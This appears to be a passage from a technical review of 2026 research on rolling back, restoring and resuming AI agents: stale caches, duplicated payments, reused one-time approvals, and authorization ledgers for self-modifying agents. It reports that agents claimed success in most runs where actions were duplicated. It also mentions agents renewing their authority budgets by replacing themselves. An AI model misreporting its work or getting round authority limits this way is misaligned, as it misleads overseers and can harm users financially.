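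Two of the seven models made the error in all nine of their cases and three made it in none, although the rejected text was in the cache every time. All seven therefore failed the first layer, but only four visibly failed the second. Seven of the 25 errors followed a step that only stated who the recipient was, so the rejected text did not have to be an order to cause an error. All 25 errors disappeared when Zhang and Yang overwrote the recipient's name in the rejected text with neutral words of equal length, which rules out the length of the cache as the cause.

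The researchers repeated the test with LangGraph's own rollback function on five of the models. LangGraph correctly removed the rejected step from its records in all 45 cases, but the agent still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of them. LangGraph worked as documented, but its rollback didn't cover the cache. Telling the model to disregard rejected content reduced the errors from 25 to 14. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to where the rejected step began, and restoring a saved copy each prevented all the errors.

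The problem arises only when an application keeps using one session's cache after the rollback. Serving systems such as vLLM avoid it by matching cached results to the text in the current request, so they don't reuse results computed from deleted text. It is not known whether the hidden caches of commercial providers have the problem.

### Restoring more than one kind of state

Two recent systems restore several kinds of state to the same moment, for different purposes. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built *DeltaBox* to provide fast rollbacks for agents that explore many possible solutions and often turn back. In their test tasks, an agent rolled back about 28 times on average. DeltaBox restores the task's files together with the memory of the agent's process, which avoids combining new files with old memory.

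DeltaBox is fast because it saves only changes. In a typical step, agents changed about 0.005% of the sandbox's file data and 12.2% of the process memory. At a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top for later changes. To roll back, it switches to the earlier layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts a new process from that copy.

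DeltaBox takes 10.83 ms to make a checkpoint, which it does while the agent waits for the model's reply, and an average of 1.86 ms to roll back. On the same tasks, E2B took 1,072 ms for a checkpoint and 425 ms for a rollback, partly because it restores an entire virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox leaves unchanged the operating system's kernel and any files outside the task's folder. The frozen processes also take up memory. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints, so DeltaBox can discard old copies and restore a version saved to disk instead, which takes 9.29 ms.

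*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to help agents finish long tasks after a mistake. It restores the workspace files and the model's context, but not running programs. The agent decides when to rewind and how far. It also writes a note about what went wrong, which AgentRewind adds to the restored context.

Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. With GPT-5.4, agents that could only continue forward completed 62.2% of the tasks, and agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. Starting again from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts gave 78.0%. Removing one part of AgentRewind at a time showed how much each contributed:

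| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores files, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both, but adds no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the context, but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding at all. It left the agent working in the current workspace with records that described an earlier version of it. *Safe to Resume?* found this kind of mismatch in most executions.

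The gain may be smaller on other tasks. Zhuang and colleagues created the 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo. On the existing benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind saves the workspace after every model or tool call and restarts the agent's program at each rewind, but Zhuang and colleagues did not measure the time or storage this takes. They also set no limit on rewinds, steps or tokens.

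AgentRewind does not save or restore `.env` files, where programs often keep secret keys. If the agent in the cloud-key task had put the new key in such a file, rewinding would leave it there but return the agent's context to a time before the key existed.

Neither system undoes changes made at an outside service. Dong and colleagues consider it safe, after a rollback, to repeat requests such as package downloads, but note that remote database writes need the other service's cooperation. AgentRewind reads the results of earlier calls from a log instead of rerunning them, so it does not resend an email sent before the checkpoint. The restored agent has no record of an email sent after the checkpoint unless its note mentions that email.

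## Preventing repeated actions and reused approvals after a restore

A restarted agent may have no record of whether it already made a payment. It can safely repeat the request if every copy carries the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognize repeats and carry out the request only once.

### Keys and durable execution

Suppose an agent sends a $500 payment with the key K7 and the reply gets lost. If the agent sends the request again with K7, the service finds the key in its records and returns the original result without paying again. The service keeps each key for a limited time, which is 24 hours in the tests in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026). In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a test service based on the rules of the payment company Stripe, under which the service also rejects a repeated key if the request's details have changed.

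Software can calculate the key from the action itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time period}).$$

A restarted agent that makes the same request in the same period gets the same key, even if it has lost its records. But a retry in the next period or a request with one changed word in its payload gets a new key. Two deliberate payments with identical details in one period would share a key, so the service would make only one of them.

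Durable execution engines such as Temporal and DBOS protect a whole program by recording the result of each completed step. After a crash, the engine reruns the program but uses the recorded results instead of repeating completed steps. This works only if the program calls the same steps in the same order. If a crash occurs after a payment but before the engine records its result, the engine will run the payment step again. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, notes that Temporal leaves this case to the developer, who has to supply an idempotency key.

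Both methods assume that a retry is identical to the original request. Ordinary programs usually satisfy this, but language models often do not.

### Why a restored agent pays twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then crashes, and its framework restores a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent writes the request again with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000. Both payments look legitimate in the bank's records.

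Setting the model to always choose its most likely output does not reliably make it produce the same text after a restore, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the result. A durable execution engine could record the model's reply before acting on it and reuse it after a crash. But a checkpoint taken before the reply does not contain it, so the restored agent has to ask the model again.

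Zheng and colleagues tested the example by running the coding agent Claude Code, with the model Qwen3-32B, against a simulated bank that rejected payments with repeated references. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. This is a small test of one model, but it shows that duplicate detection can fail when the model writes the reference.

Zheng and colleagues found at least 45 reported issues involving repeated actions and related problems across 12 agent frameworks and tools. Users of CrewAI reported emails sent again, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. Google warns in its documentation for the Agent Development Kit that rewinding does not undo external effects. Some of the reports do not involve a restore, such as those of tools running twice when a voice agent starts its reply early. According to Zheng and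 colleagues, none of the 12 ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

### Replay or fork

Part of the remedy is to let ordinary software create the key and store it outside the checkpoint. The software then has to decide whether a call after a restore is a retry, which should reuse the old key, or a new action. Zheng and colleagues propose a component called ACRFence to make this decision. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as references and timestamps. There are three possible results:

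- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without running the tool. This is a replay.
- If the purpose differs, for example because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent the log. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task, called a fork.
- If the call relies on a credential that the agent has already used up, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

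The paper tests the problem but does not implement ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong. If the model mistook a new $500 payment for a repeat, the agent would receive the old confirmation and Bob would never get the second payment. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might fool the model.

### A used approval stays used

A restore can also return an agent to a time when it held an unused one-time approval. The agent then has the approval again and no memory of using it. Zheng and colleagues therefore require that a used approval stay used after any restore.

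The service that accepts an approval can prevent its reuse by recording that it has been used. A service that checks only the signature can't distinguish a used approval from an unused one. In tests, such a service accepted both reused approvals, while a service with a record of use rejected every one. Like the record of effects, the record of use must be kept outside the restored state, or a restore would erase it. Keeping it on a server is not enough if that server is restored too. Users of HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and keys, found that a single-use token could reappear when they restored Vault's database from a snapshot.

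Ordinary permissions cause a similar problem, since their owner may have withdrawn them after the checkpoint. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that compares saved permissions with current ones when it starts a new agent from a checkpoint. If $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the set of permissions in the checkpoint, $C_{\text{now}}$ the set the original agent still holds, and $M$ the limit for the current task, the new agent's permissions satisfy

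$$C_{\text{new}} \subseteq C_{\text{saved}} \cap C_{\text{now}} \cap M.$$

Suppose a checkpoint contains permission to read a folder, permission to write to it and a one-time approval to send an email. If the owner has since withdrawn the write permission, the new agent can only read the folder. Agent libOS drops the email approval whether or not the original agent has used it, because it removes every permission with a limited number of uses. This avoids copying the approval, but the new agent may have to ask for another.

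### Replacing and rolling back the agent itself

Some agents edit their own code, create successors and sometimes return to an earlier version. If each version receives a fresh copy of the original permissions, the agent can renew its budget by replacing itself. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, prevent this with a ledger that the agents cannot change. Each running version is a "generation" with its own identity and share of the authority. The ledger applies a different rule to each kind of change:

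- **Replacement** deactivates the old generation and activates the new one in a single step, so the two never hold authority together.
- **Forking** deactivates the parent and divides its remaining budget among its successors, much as an agent divides a budget when it delegates work.
- **Rollback** creates a new generation that runs the old code. It needs a new approval and does not recover any budget that earlier generations spent.

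Spending by earlier generations still counts towards the limit of the original grant. If the grant is 100 units and an agent has spent 90, it has at most 10 left after a rollback to code from before the spending. If the ledger restored the old budget of 100 instead, total spending could reach 190.

Old approvals do not work for the restored generation either, because each approval is valid for only one generation's identifier. The ledger calculates this identifier from the generation's code and settings, its ancestry and a sequence number that never repeats, so the restored generation has a new identifier even if its code is identical to that of an earlier generation. As in AgentCap, revoking an ancestor also blocks all its descendants.

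Zhu and Wang proved these properties assuming that every protected action passes through the ledger's checks and that the ledger can identify who is making a request. Their prototype does not authenticate callers, so a real deployment would have to add authentication. The prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases, while a simpler rule that checked each generation against a fixed limit got 29 right. The simpler rule's mistakes included letting two successors each receive a full copy of their parent's authority. When Zhu and Wang stopped the prototype at 16 points during a replacement, it always recovered with exactly one generation active.

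### What resuming should guarantee

Developers also need to know what their framework does when a task continues after a crash or a pause for approval. Khan wrote a contract for this with six main properties:

- **Prefix continuation:** the task continues from its last recorded state. The framework may run earlier code again only if it uses recorded results in place of that code's effects.
- **Effect exactly-once:** no effect happens more than once on the same branch of a task.
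- **Fork determinism:** if a user deliberately answers an earlier question again to start a new branch, the branch follows the new answer.
- **Checkpoint validity:** the framework refuses to save data that does not fit the task's declared format.
- **Consume-once:** only one reply can use up a request for approval, and a stray copy of that reply causes no effects.
- **Recovery determinism:** two recoveries from identical records make the same choice about which steps to repeat.

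A framework that never resumed anything would satisfy all six, so Khan adds a requirement that tasks eventually finish.

The contract also requires a way to mark a reply as a retry or a fork. Suppose a user answers "yes" to a payment request and a second "yes" arrives. The framework must do nothing if the network duplicated the message, but must pay again if the user wants a second branch with its own payment. If the second "yes" is identical in both cases, the framework will respond the same way and get one of them wrong. Choosing at random does not help, because the probabilities of being right in the two cases add up to at most one. An identifier on each reply lets the framework distinguish a retry from a fork.

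Khan modelled a system that follows the contract and used a model checker to look for violations of the six properties. It found none in a small version with 59 distinct states or in a larger one with 7.4 million. A machine-checked proof extends the result to versions of any size that meet the model's assumptions. Khan also added faults based on real frameworks and used the checker to find their consequences. For example, restarting a task from its first step broke three of the six properties.

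These proofs apply to the model and do not show that any framework follows the contract. The first model treated accepting an approval as a single instantaneous step, so it could not represent two programs accepting the same approval. Khan wrote a second model to cover this case.

### Five frameworks and three ways of storing state

Khan tested five frameworks with scripted tasks that did not use a language model. A separate ledger counted the effects, so the results did not depend on the frameworks' own records.

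| Framework | Main findings |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Did not repeat completed steps after a pause for approval, but did after a crash. Ignored a changed answer on a new branch and saved invalid data without warning. |
| CrewAI | Repeated completed steps after a restore, although its documentation promises otherwise. |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Passed every test of one way of pausing. The other way repeats earlier code, as its documentation warns. |
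| pydantic-graph | Caused no duplicates after a crash in the middle of a step, because it could not resume at all. |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Repeated no effects after a restore and rejected damaged state. Several properties did not apply or remained untested. |

The separate ledger was essential for CrewAI. In one test, the framework's final total was correct, at 11, even though a completed step had run twice. CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the starting values, which hid the repetition. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the framework's records looked correct.

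Khan compared LangGraph's behavior with storage in memory, in SQLite and in PostgreSQL. The faults were the same in all three because LangGraph decides which steps to run in code above the storage layer. In a two-step task, Khan stopped the program after each of its five save operations. Four of those stops left the task unfinished, and LangGraph repeated completed work after each of the four.

LangGraph ignored a duplicate approval if it arrived after the task had finished. But when two programs submitted the same approval at the same time, the approved action ran twice in all ten trials on each database. With 16 programs, it ran 16 times. LangGraph records an approval as used only when the approved step ends, so a slow step leaves more time for a duplicate to run the action again.

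### Repairing LangGraph

Khan's repair, REMIT, is a layer between LangGraph and its storage. The first version tried to stop the second program when it saved its use of the approval, but by then the program had already carried out the action. In the working version, a program must claim the pending approval when it loads the checkpoint that contains it. The program does this by adding an entry to the shared database, which accepts only one such entry. REMIT blocks any other program before that program can run the approved step. With this version, the action happened exactly once in all ten trials on each database, and also when the two programs ran on different machines.

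Developers have to turn on REMIT's protection against reused approvals. LangGraph loads a checkpoint the same way whether a program is resuming the task or only inspecting it, so inspecting it could use up the approval unless the program specifies that it is not resuming. REMIT also makes a new branch follow a changed answer and rejects invalid data before LangGraph saves it. It changed running time by less than 5% in a single-program test.

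Khan proved that REMIT's core recovery decision is correct, and an automatic check ensures that the published code for this decision matches the proved code line by line. The complete package has no such proof. If an action takes effect just before its record is lost, the outside service still needs an idempotency key to prevent a repeat.

Developers could also switch to a durable execution system such as DBOS. It passed all of Khan's tests on a similar task, partly because it has an explicit command for starting a branch and accepts a key with each reply. However, it took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to continue after an approval, and developers would have to restructure their programs around it.

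### When nobody knows whether a call worked

None of these methods reveals what happened to a request whose reply never came. The request may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have finished without yet appearing in the service's search results. Liu and colleagues work out how many times the action happens in each case:

| What the agent does after a timeout | The request failed | It is still running and will succeed | It succeeded but does not appear yet |
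|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | Once | Once | Once |
| Retries with a different key | Once | Twice | Twice |
| Does not retry | Never | Once | Once |

They consider a retry justified only if a valid original key protects it, or if evidence proves that the first request ended without effect and cannot take effect later. A search that finds nothing does not prove this.

Li proved that checking alone cannot prevent repeated actions when a service accepts no keys and sets no limit on delays. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time $T$ if its first request has failed, which it can only do by sending the request again. Now suppose the first request instead takes effect after a delay $\delta$, and its result takes a further time $\lambda$ to appear. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, every check before the retry gives the same answer as if the request had failed, so the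 agent sends it again and the action happens twice. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait until that has passed and then check, but few services publish one.

In Li's study, the strongest models duplicated an action after losing a reply in only 0.5% of runs when an immediate check could show whether the action had happened, but in 56% when the request was still running. Letting agents attach a key to every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% overall. Having software attach the keys raised the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once to 99%. The agents' own reports were not a reliable way to detect duplicates, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

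Models can also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "alternative key string". Two stronger models used the valid key every time, but if software stores the key and attaches it automatically, the model doesn't have to choose.

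### Choosing what to do next

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a controller for these situations, which they describe in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. It can query a service, send a request, wait, compensate for an earlier action or hand the task to a person. At each step, it does the following:

1. It lists every state of the outside services that fits the evidence so far.
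2. It rules out any action that could cause a new violation, such as a second payment, in any of those states. It does this even if the state is very unlikely.
3. It searches through the remaining actions and their possible results. It prefers the action most likely to lead to a provably safe finish, then the one that completes more of the task, then the cheapest.
4. After acting, it removes the states that do not fit the new evidence and chooses again.

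Suppose a request to create an invoice times out. If the idempotency key is still valid, the controller can safely send the request again. If the key has expired, the controller can query the service or wait until the first request can no longer take effect. It can compensate only for actions that the service can reverse, and if a compensating request times out, it treats that outcome as uncertain too. It declares the task complete only if the goal is met in every state the service could still be in and will stay met after all pending requests have finished.

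Zhu and colleagues tested the controller on 37 simulated cases, and it safely completed 28. Three simpler methods that used the same safety check, including a fixed set of rules, also safely completed 28. Compared with the fixed rules, the controller's search reduced simulated fees from 192 units to 188 but increased computing time from 0.14 to 9.5 seconds. Most of the benefit therefore came from the safety check and sensible rules.

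The controller's advice was more useful to language models. Two small models safely completed 30 of 58 cases when given its recommendations and 9 when given only the evidence. The models still proposed each action, and the safety check blocked unsafe proposals in both conditions. The study did not test whether advice from the simpler rules would have worked as well.

All these results depend on the controller having an unusually complete description of the outside services, which listed in advance every possible outcome of a request, including possible delays. If a real service behaved in a way missing from that list, the controller might wrongly classify a retry as safe.

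In nine of the 37 cases, none of the four methods could certify a safe finish, and in six of those, they handed the task to a person. In one case, the requested change had already happened, but the service offered no way to look it up, so the controller could not confirm that the task was complete.
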